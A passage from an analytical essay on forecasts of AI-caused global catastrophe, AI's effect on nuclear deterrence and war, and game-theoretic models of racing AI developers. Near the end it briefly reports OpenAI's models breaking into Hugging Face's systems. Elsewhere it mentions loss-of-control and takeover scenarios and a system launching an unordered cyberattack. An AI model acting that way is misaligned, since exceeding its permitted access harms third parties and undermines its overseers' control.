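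Metaculus forecasters see the same contrast. Metaculus reported in September 2024 that they gave a nuclear catastrophe, if it occurred, a 5% chance of killing at least 95% of humanity, compared with 8% for a biological catastrophe and 65% for one caused by AI. The AI forecast is unstable, however, and has also stood at 30%, with 309 people forecasting, on the page for Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019). The forecasts make AI only 1.4 times as likely as nuclear war to cause a global catastrophe, but about 18 times as likely to cause near-extinction if the 65% figure is used, or about eight times if the 30% figure is used.

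The site's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and was about 11% in late 2024. Some of that change was presumably a reasonable response to news. Astral Codex Ten notes that the site is popular with people who already worry about existential risk. The question will not be settled until 2101.

Ord's estimates also differ from everyone else's partly because they are for a different outcome. Some existential catastrophes leave people alive, and neither of the XPT's measures would count those.

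When the XPT's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on these risks. They probably favoured AI for new money because they thought it was more neglected, which doesn't mean they thought it was the greater danger.

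### What experts expected in mid-2026

The XPT ended before the release of ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts are badly out of date. LEAP, which is more recent, surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025. The experts are a broader group than the XPT's, though all have a professional interest in AI.

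The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets out the results. Respondents considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI at:

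| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts seem to expect some of the risk to persist beyond the transition to powerful AI. In the rapid scenario, about half of the century's risk comes after 2050, two decades after AI has caught up with the best humans, although the implied annual risk falls from about 0.2% before 2050 to about 0.1% afterwards.

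The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute also calculated AI's share of each respondent's total risk, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. If the 2% risk from AI under slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%. That leaves about 5% for other causes, the same as under rapid progress. This inference is rough, because medians of different quantities need not combine this way. It suggests that the experts expect about the same risk from other causes whether AI progress is rapid or slow. If they thought powerful AI would prevent many wars and pandemics, we might expect the remainder to be smaller under rapid progress.

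Forecasts for the two scenarios can be combined by anyone willing to say how likely each is. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, and we ignore everything between the two, the overall risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is roughly

*p* × 10% + (1 − *p*) × 2%

With *p* at 25% this comes to 4%, and at 50% to 6%. No value of *p* gives the 12% that the XPT's AI specialists gave in 2022. AI has advanced much faster than they expected, so the lower figure is most likely due to LEAP asking a different set of experts. Finding *p* is also difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed correcting after readers spotted a mistake about an early scenario question, which had asked panellists to predict what the panel would think rather than how likely each scenario was.

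The same survey also covered much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The threshold of 50 deaths is 16 million times lower than the one for a global catastrophe, so quoting the two results together as "the risk of an AI disaster" would be badly misleading. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a third threshold, defining a "catastrophic" outcome as a million deaths or $100 billion.

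Death counts barely reflect some harms. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The experts also expected Americans to report 52% more losses from cybercrime in 2031 under rapid progress than under slow progress.

### Does speed itself cause the difference?

LEAP's conditional forecasts describe what forecasters would expect if they learned that AI progress had been rapid. Learning this would also change their beliefs about other things, such as how fiercely countries were competing, so the forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths.

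An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be reckless or careful about AI. In a reckless world the chance of catastrophe is 11%, and in a careful one it is 1%, whatever the speed of progress. Nine in ten reckless worlds have rapid progress, compared with one in ten careful worlds. Someone who learns only how fast progress has been should then forecast:

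- rapid progress: 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%
- slow progress: 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These figures match the panel's, even though speed has no effect in this example. The forecasts would instead understate the effect of speed if rapid progress were more common in worlds where safety research goes well.

In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. So speed probably causes part of the fivefold difference, but we can't tell from the survey how much.

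The scenarios also differ in how long people live with AI that equals the best humans. In the fast scenario they do so for seventy years of the century, while in the slow one it may be fifty years, twenty, or none. A policy that delayed such AI from 2030 to 2035 would leave most of that exposure in place, so it should not be expected to cut a 10% risk to 2%. The risk could also be quite different depending on whether progress is slow because the technology is difficult or because governments have agreed to hold it back.

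### Where does an AI-assisted pandemic belong?

Suppose a terrorist uses an AI model to design a virus that kills a billion people. A forecaster could count this under AI, engineered pandemics, or both. Similarly, if a nuclear war begins because an AI system mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, a forecaster could count it under AI, nuclear war, or both.

The choice can decide the ranking. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a global catastrophe this century, made up as follows:

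| How it happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI systems act against people's wishes | 2% |
| People use AI to make a pandemic | 2% |
| AI starts or worsens a war | 3% |
| AI plays no important part | 3% |

AI's share is 20% if only the first row counts as AI risk, and 70% if the first three rows all count. These two answers are further apart than LEAP's 30% and 67%, even though the person's beliefs about the future are the same in both cases.

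LEAP asked about catastrophes "directly caused" by AI, a phrase open to interpretation. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that it was hard to imagine a disaster without it. Those who gave it a small share thought the other dangers were substantial on their own. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what counts as "directly caused" by AI.

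Ord's figure has the same ambiguity. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* distinguishes several things that "unaligned AI" might cover, from a system that seizes power for itself to one that faithfully serves a tyrant. Ord wrote mainly about AI seizing control. He also mentioned misuse and a gradual shift to a world run by machines, but didn't make clear whether his 1 in 10 included them. By contrast, Growiec and Prettner (2026) explicitly limit *The Economics of p(doom)* to AI takeover, and state that the total risk must be greater because accidents and misuse add to it.

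The XPT's categories could overlap or leave gaps. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Bridget Williams noticed that experts gave much higher estimates than superforecasters for deadly engineered pandemics, but similar estimates for the specific routes the tournament asked about, such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states or terrorists. The experts may have been thinking of a virus released by an AI system, which none of those questions clearly covered.

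For the same reason, the figures for separate dangers need not add up to the figure for a catastrophe from any cause. Two catastrophes could also happen in the same century. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives the example of a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. Each would count towards the figure for its own danger, but together they would count only once in the total.

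For most decisions, how much risk AI adds matters more than how that risk is labelled. If AI would raise the chance of an engineered pandemic from 1% to 3%, it adds two percentage points, whether that increase is counted as AI risk or pandemic risk. Better safeguards on AI models or faster vaccines might remove some of the added risk. Estimates of how much AI adds to other risks are much scarcer than rankings of risks. XPT forecasters listed the effect of advanced AI on the danger of nuclear war among the things they were unsure about.

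## Does AI change the risk of war and natural disaster?

Researchers have described how AI could make war more likely and how it could help prevent one. AI can also protect people from natural hazards, for example through earlier flood warnings and faster work on vaccines.

### Three ways to lose a race

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a country that races to build superintelligence could lose because a rival gets there first, the race starts a war, or people lose control of the AI. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new, and if it happened, it would no longer matter which country had won.

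Going faster with AI makes a country less likely to be overtaken, but it also leaves less time for safety work and gives a rival that is falling behind more reason to attack.

How bad it is to come second depends on whether the winner's lead would last. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow. Once one side has automated AI research, its systems could speed up work on their own successors, widening the gap until that side can interfere with its rivals' AI projects and eventually dominate those rivals militarily. Some analysts doubt this because spies could steal the leader's advances.

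Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued in 2024 that the United States should race so that it could later use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack as the United States pulled ahead, and that American leaders would choose safety once ahead.

They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public signs that China is trying to get there first, and they note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China its fairly advanced H200 chips. The lack of public signs is weak evidence, since a government with a secret programme would also keep quiet. American policy has since tightened. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

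### How a race could lead to war

Armed forces want AI partly because it is fast, and a faster war leaves leaders less time to think. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI), Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes how China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its opponents. Liao fears that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, but notes that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that an AI race also leaves governments less time to calm crises and negotiate agreements.

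In the extreme case, a machine would decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partial precedent, a system known as the dead hand, to retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand over this decision, because an enemy could deceive the system and there is very little data to train it on. That seems right about a formal transfer of authority, but an officer with a few minutes to decide may in practice just approve what the system recommends if it has always been right before. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov had to overrule a machine to avoid passing on a false alarm.

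AI also makes it harder to tell who is stronger. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but even a model's developers have trouble measuring its abilities. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 how disagreement about relative strength can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both think their chances are even, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so any settlement that gives each side more than 40 is better for both. But if each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 70 − 10 = 60. No settlement can give both sides 60 out of 100, so they may fight. One side might also badly misjudge its odds because it doesn't know that an enemy has already hacked its systems.

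AI might also raise the risk of nuclear war by weakening *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described this ability as the central pillar of deterrence. AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a reliable missile defence. Even a false belief that this was possible could be dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to use them first. Its rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike even earlier.

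Finally, a state might attack a rival's AI projects before the rival's lead became permanent. Suppose its leaders think there is a probability *p* that the rival will otherwise gain lasting dominance. An attack on the rival's data centres has a probability *s* of preventing this and a probability *q* of starting a nuclear war. If the leaders consider dominance and nuclear war equally bad, attacking looks better to them when

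*s* × *p* > *q*

With *s* at 50% and *q* at 20%, they would attack only if they thought dominance was more than 40% likely.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this condition holds today. Most policymakers would probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so put *p* low. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, so *s* may be small too. *q* is large because the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But leaders' estimate of *p* could jump if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, and the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A race would also give both powers more reason to fight over Taiwan and its chip factories.

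TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same incentives. If each side could threaten to sabotage the other's data centres, perhaps neither would dare to seek a monopoly, much as fear of retaliation restrained both sides in the Cold War. This would only work if each side knew how close the other was to superintelligence, and AI makes that difficult to know.

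### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even an enemy with a much larger economy or better drones can't safely invade that state. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make invading it far too dangerous.

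To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy almost every enemy weapon at once or intercept almost every missile fired back. Suppose it must destroy 100 targets and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying them all is only 37% (0.99^100). Even with a 99.9% chance for each target, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one survives. The attacker cannot rehearse the operation under real conditions, so its leaders would have little reason to trust such estimates.

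*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview summary, notes that even a 95% effective strike would leave the attacker open to enormous damage. The surviving 5% would be about 85 of Russia's deployed warheads, or about 30 of China's total.

But the targets might not be independent, because an AI system that broke into a country's nuclear command network could disable many weapons at once. Fearon answers that states can isolate these networks more thoroughly from outside computers, and that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons physically. States could also deploy decoys, keep bombers in the air or put missile submarines in large lakes, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not follow.

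AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* objects that a state behind in AI might not manage this in time. It suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, letting the leading country rapidly build enough to threaten another country's whole arsenal. This is a serious objection to relying on expensive countermeasures such as new submarines, but a weaker one to relying on decoys or better-isolated networks, which a country can prepare without matching its rival's industry.

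Fearon's case is convincing on whether a disarming strike would work, but much less reassuring about the risk of war, because some of the countermeasures are themselves dangerous. A state worried about missile defences could smuggle small nuclear bombs into enemy cities, or fix its missiles' targets before launch so that nobody could redirect them afterwards. Both would help preserve deterrence, but smuggled bombs would make an accidental or unauthorised explosion more likely, and fixed targets would make a mistaken launch harder to undo. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence may bring new dangers, and he thinks a deliberate surprise attack is less likely than a war that starts because both sides are afraid in a crisis.

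Fearon is more worried that AI will help small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. Deterrence offers little protection against such groups because they have no territory or cities to threaten with retaliation.

### Could better AI make crises safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. Shortening this period could therefore make the world safer. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate crises, for example to see how a rival might interpret a blockade. If both sides' simulations produced similar results, they would be less likely to misread each other. In the bargaining example, agreeing on the odds made a settlement possible. AI could also help to verify arms control agreements.

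Kreps's argument depends on AI developers and governments being fairly open about their progress, and a race tends to make them more secretive. Kreps recognises this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. Published test results and the visible size of data centres might give rivals enough information without revealing every secret. But governments could also require this disclosure while AI developed slowly, so this is mainly an argument for openness.

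The history that Kreps cites does not clearly favour speed either. Between 1945 and 1962, uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those over Berlin and Cuba. The Cuban crisis came 13 years after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so both sides had long had the technology. AGI might likewise arrive without making anyone's intentions clearer.

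It would also be hard to know whether to trust a simulation. Forecasters can check a weather model against the next day's weather, but there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers to check a war model against. Two governments that trusted the same faulty simulation might agree and both be wrong. AI seems more immediately useful for narrower tasks whose results people can verify, such as checking satellite images for treaty breaches.

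### What the United States and China said in November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump told reporters that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

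China's account was more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he does not mention military decisions in the reported remarks.

VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Earlier meetings had left more on paper:

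| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden and Xi, November 2024 | People must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | In both governments' accounts |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents | In a White House fact sheet |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | People must always take part in military decisions that use AI | None released |

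The 2024 commitment, described in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, covers much less than the 2026 agreement but is clearer. Bessent described the new agreement in two ways, once as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and once as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". Under the narrower version, a general could approve an operation and let a machine choose every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check that both sides were keeping to it.

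Even a well-written rule on human involvement would remove only part of the risk of war, because it would forbid automated launches but not give leaders more time, show them who was ahead or make their weapons safer from attack. A channel for AI incidents could do more in a crisis if officials used it to explain, for example, that a malfunctioning system had carried out a cyberattack nobody ordered.

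In their joint statement against nuclear war, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Such declarations warrant caution. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that the leaders of five nuclear powers, including Russia, made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began to hint at using nuclear weapons.

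### AI against natural hazards and disease

According to Fearon, AI can make rapid progress on well-defined computing problems, such as working out how a protein folds, and a solution may quickly lead to a new drug or vaccine. Progress is slower where success depends on many people changing what they do. This distinction helps in judging what AI can do about natural disasters.

AI has already improved weather forecasting, which is a well-defined problem. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began regularly using an AI model alongside its conventional one, which simulates atmospheric physics. The centre reported that the AI model was up to 20% better than the conventional one on some measures. On rivers without gauges, Google's AI flood model, published in 2024, predicted floods five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system did on the day itself.

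Both are specialised models trained on past records, so people can benefit from them without more capable general AI. Many places still lack a way to get warnings to everyone at risk, and somewhere safe for them to go. These models also do little about the rarest and worst disasters. Their training data contain no super-eruption and no nuclear winter, so their forecasts would probably be least reliable when people most needed to know where crops could still grow.

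In disease surveillance, too, detection is only part of the problem. On 31 December 2019 software from BlueDot, a Canadian company, flagged an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, but this early warning did not stop COVID-19 from spreading around the world. Better software could pick out fainter signals, but clinics would still have to test patients and share the results, and governments would have to be willing to act before they were certain.

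Vaccine design was not the main delay in that pandemic either. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time between. For a familiar kind of virus, faster design would save days, while larger factories and trials prepared in advance could save months. More capable AI could matter much more for a disease such as HIV, for which researchers have sought an effective vaccine for decades, or for an engineered virus unlike any known one.

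Software can find asteroids by searching telescope images for faint moving points, including old images that astronomers have already examined. But it cannot find an asteroid that no telescope has photographed. Finding most of the remaining asteroids will take new observations, some of them from space, and deflecting one would take a spacecraft that is ready to launch. A more capable language model might help engineers design the telescopes and spacecraft, but it would not remove the need for them.

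Of these uses, medicine could benefit most from more capable general models. These models could also do the most harm there, because a model with enough knowledge of viruses to design new vaccines might also help someone design a new virus.

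## Does competition make developers less careful?

The companies that build powerful AI compete with one another, and a company that spends time on safety can lose its lead. How much less careful this makes them depends on how close their rivals are, how much they mind losing, and whether they can see what the others are doing.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so raising s sets a team back as much as lowering c by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

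A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than d below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the follower has two options:

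- It can overtake, with safety just under s − d. Its AI then works with about that probability, so it expects about s − d.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the follower, so it expects s(1 − e).

Overtaking is better when s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. A leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore choose a safety level of at most d/e, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

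With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. The follower could then overtake with safety of 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2, or let the leader win, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The follower never wins in this version of the model, but the leader takes large risks to deter it from overtaking.

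### More teams, more information

In the full model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less on taking risks. With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
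|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information about teams' positions does too. A team that knows a rival is close behind has much more reason to cut safety a little than a team that knows nothing about its position, because the cut is more likely to change the result.

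However, extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. At enmity of 0.5 and μ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Full information can also be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

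The model greatly simplifies the race by assuming that teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, that only the winner gains anything, and that every precaution slows a team down. In reality, some safety work also makes a product better, since customers want an AI system that does what they ask, so a company has reason to do that work even in a close race.

### When firms can respond to each other

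Real companies compete for years, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can speed up or slow down development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race at top speed or keep pace with safety research.

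Suppose, for illustration, that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Developing at top speed raises a firm's own profits by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 25%. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by about 5% a year, and if both pace themselves, by about 2.5%. With a constant risk of disaster whenever technology is ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

| Yearly risk of disaster while ahead of safety | What the firms do |
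|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | They race, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the risk |
| 2.5% to 15% | Each paces itself if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race |
| Above 15% | Pacing can last, but constant racing cannot |

A firm that slows down alone gives up 15% growth. When the risk is above 15%, the firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

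This is more hopeful than the 2013 model, because danger can make firms hold back. But the firms count a disaster only as lost profit. In this example they would accept a risk of 2% a year, or 18% over a decade, which most other people presumably would not. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to others. Faster safety research would help too. If it moved at 90% of the firms' top speed, the two thresholds would fall to 0.5% and 3%.

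Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company whose internal models stay hidden for some time can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company, could shorten this delay. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' result that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas firms that keep watching each other can use it to slow down together.

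At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. If both meant it, their problem is a lack of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would continue even if the other stopped.

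In *Racing to Ruin*, which quotes this exchange, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop for good but suspect that their rival never will. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they might stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. If trust is high, two rational firms will very rarely race for ever. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

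### Racing at a loss

Companies may keep racing even when they expect the race to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, each spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

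An invented example shows how this works. Four firms are racing, with a 30% chance of a disaster that would cost every firm 100, including those that stayed out. A fifth firm that stays out therefore expects to lose 30. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 32%, and if there is no disaster it has a one in five chance of a prize worth 50. It then expects

−32 + 0.68 × 0.2 × 50 = −25.2

The fifth firm would prefer that nobody raced, but since the others are racing, it does better to join them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that rivals deploy early as if there were no risk, no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

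Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can make the race safer if it can convincingly commit to going slowly, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too. Anthropic made roughly this kind of promise in 2023 and withdrew it in 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The framework set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

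The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Three commitments now depend on what rivals do:

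- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

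The first of these closely resembles the d/e rule, since the company promises to be more careful when it has a larger lead. But the condition will be hard to meet, because competitors can keep their best models private.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones was about to reach the same level of capability. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still see drawbacks in giving up the promise. The risk to its reputation gave Anthropic a reason to keep it, a pause would have been a convincing signal of danger, and other companies may now weaken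 their own promises.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and some of the safeguards that might be needed were beyond any single company, including security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. The company also acknowledged that it had not yet had to pause while others pressed on, which was the situation it feared.

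Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and in April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The change is strong evidence that competition makes companies unwilling to promise restraint that could put them at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has become less careful with its current models.

### Signs of haste and signs of restraint

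In April 2025 OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this policy. If several companies have such policies, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards, although OpenAI's conditions should limit how far it lowers its own.

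There is less evidence about testing. The Decoder mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. This is what the theory predicts, but the company was also relying more on automated tests, which take less time. A shorter review is not necessarily worse, though it leaves less time to investigate odd results.

Employees have described the pressure more directly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must reach superintelligence first. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave a similar explanation and also cited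 commercial incentives. Yet eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon did not think Anthropic was cutting corners at the time and was more worried that a careful company would eventually have to accept greater risks to keep up.

A company that thinks its rivals are irresponsible has high enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, even if it bears them no ill will, because it expects their success to turn out badly. If every company thinks this about the others, they all have reason to give up safety to win, even though at most one of them can be right that it is the most responsible.

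OpenAI has also shown restraint. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it put a two-week pause on training aimed at deployment and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many other projects also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) disclosed that the company had held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

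Two weeks is a short delay, and an embarrassing break-in gave OpenAI commercial reasons to be careful. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports analysts and former officials saying that the leading companies seemed to be seeking public favour while both were preparing to sell shares. A delay can reduce risk whatever the motive. But if OpenAI slowed down mainly to protect its business, it may speed up again when it starts losing customers because of delays.

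These delays fit the 2026 models more easily than the 2013 model, in which a leader gives up as much safety as it must to stay ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm may slow down for purely selfish reasons once it thinks the danger is high enough. Two serious incidents in one summer could well have changed companies' estimates of the danger.

### Does a careful competitor make the race safer?

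Anthropic hoped that its framework would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. There is some evidence that this worked. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies introduced similar filters to block help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have since adopted their own frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now draw on them. Some of this might have happened without Anthropic, but a company that cared only about speed would have little reason to copy a rival's safeguards.

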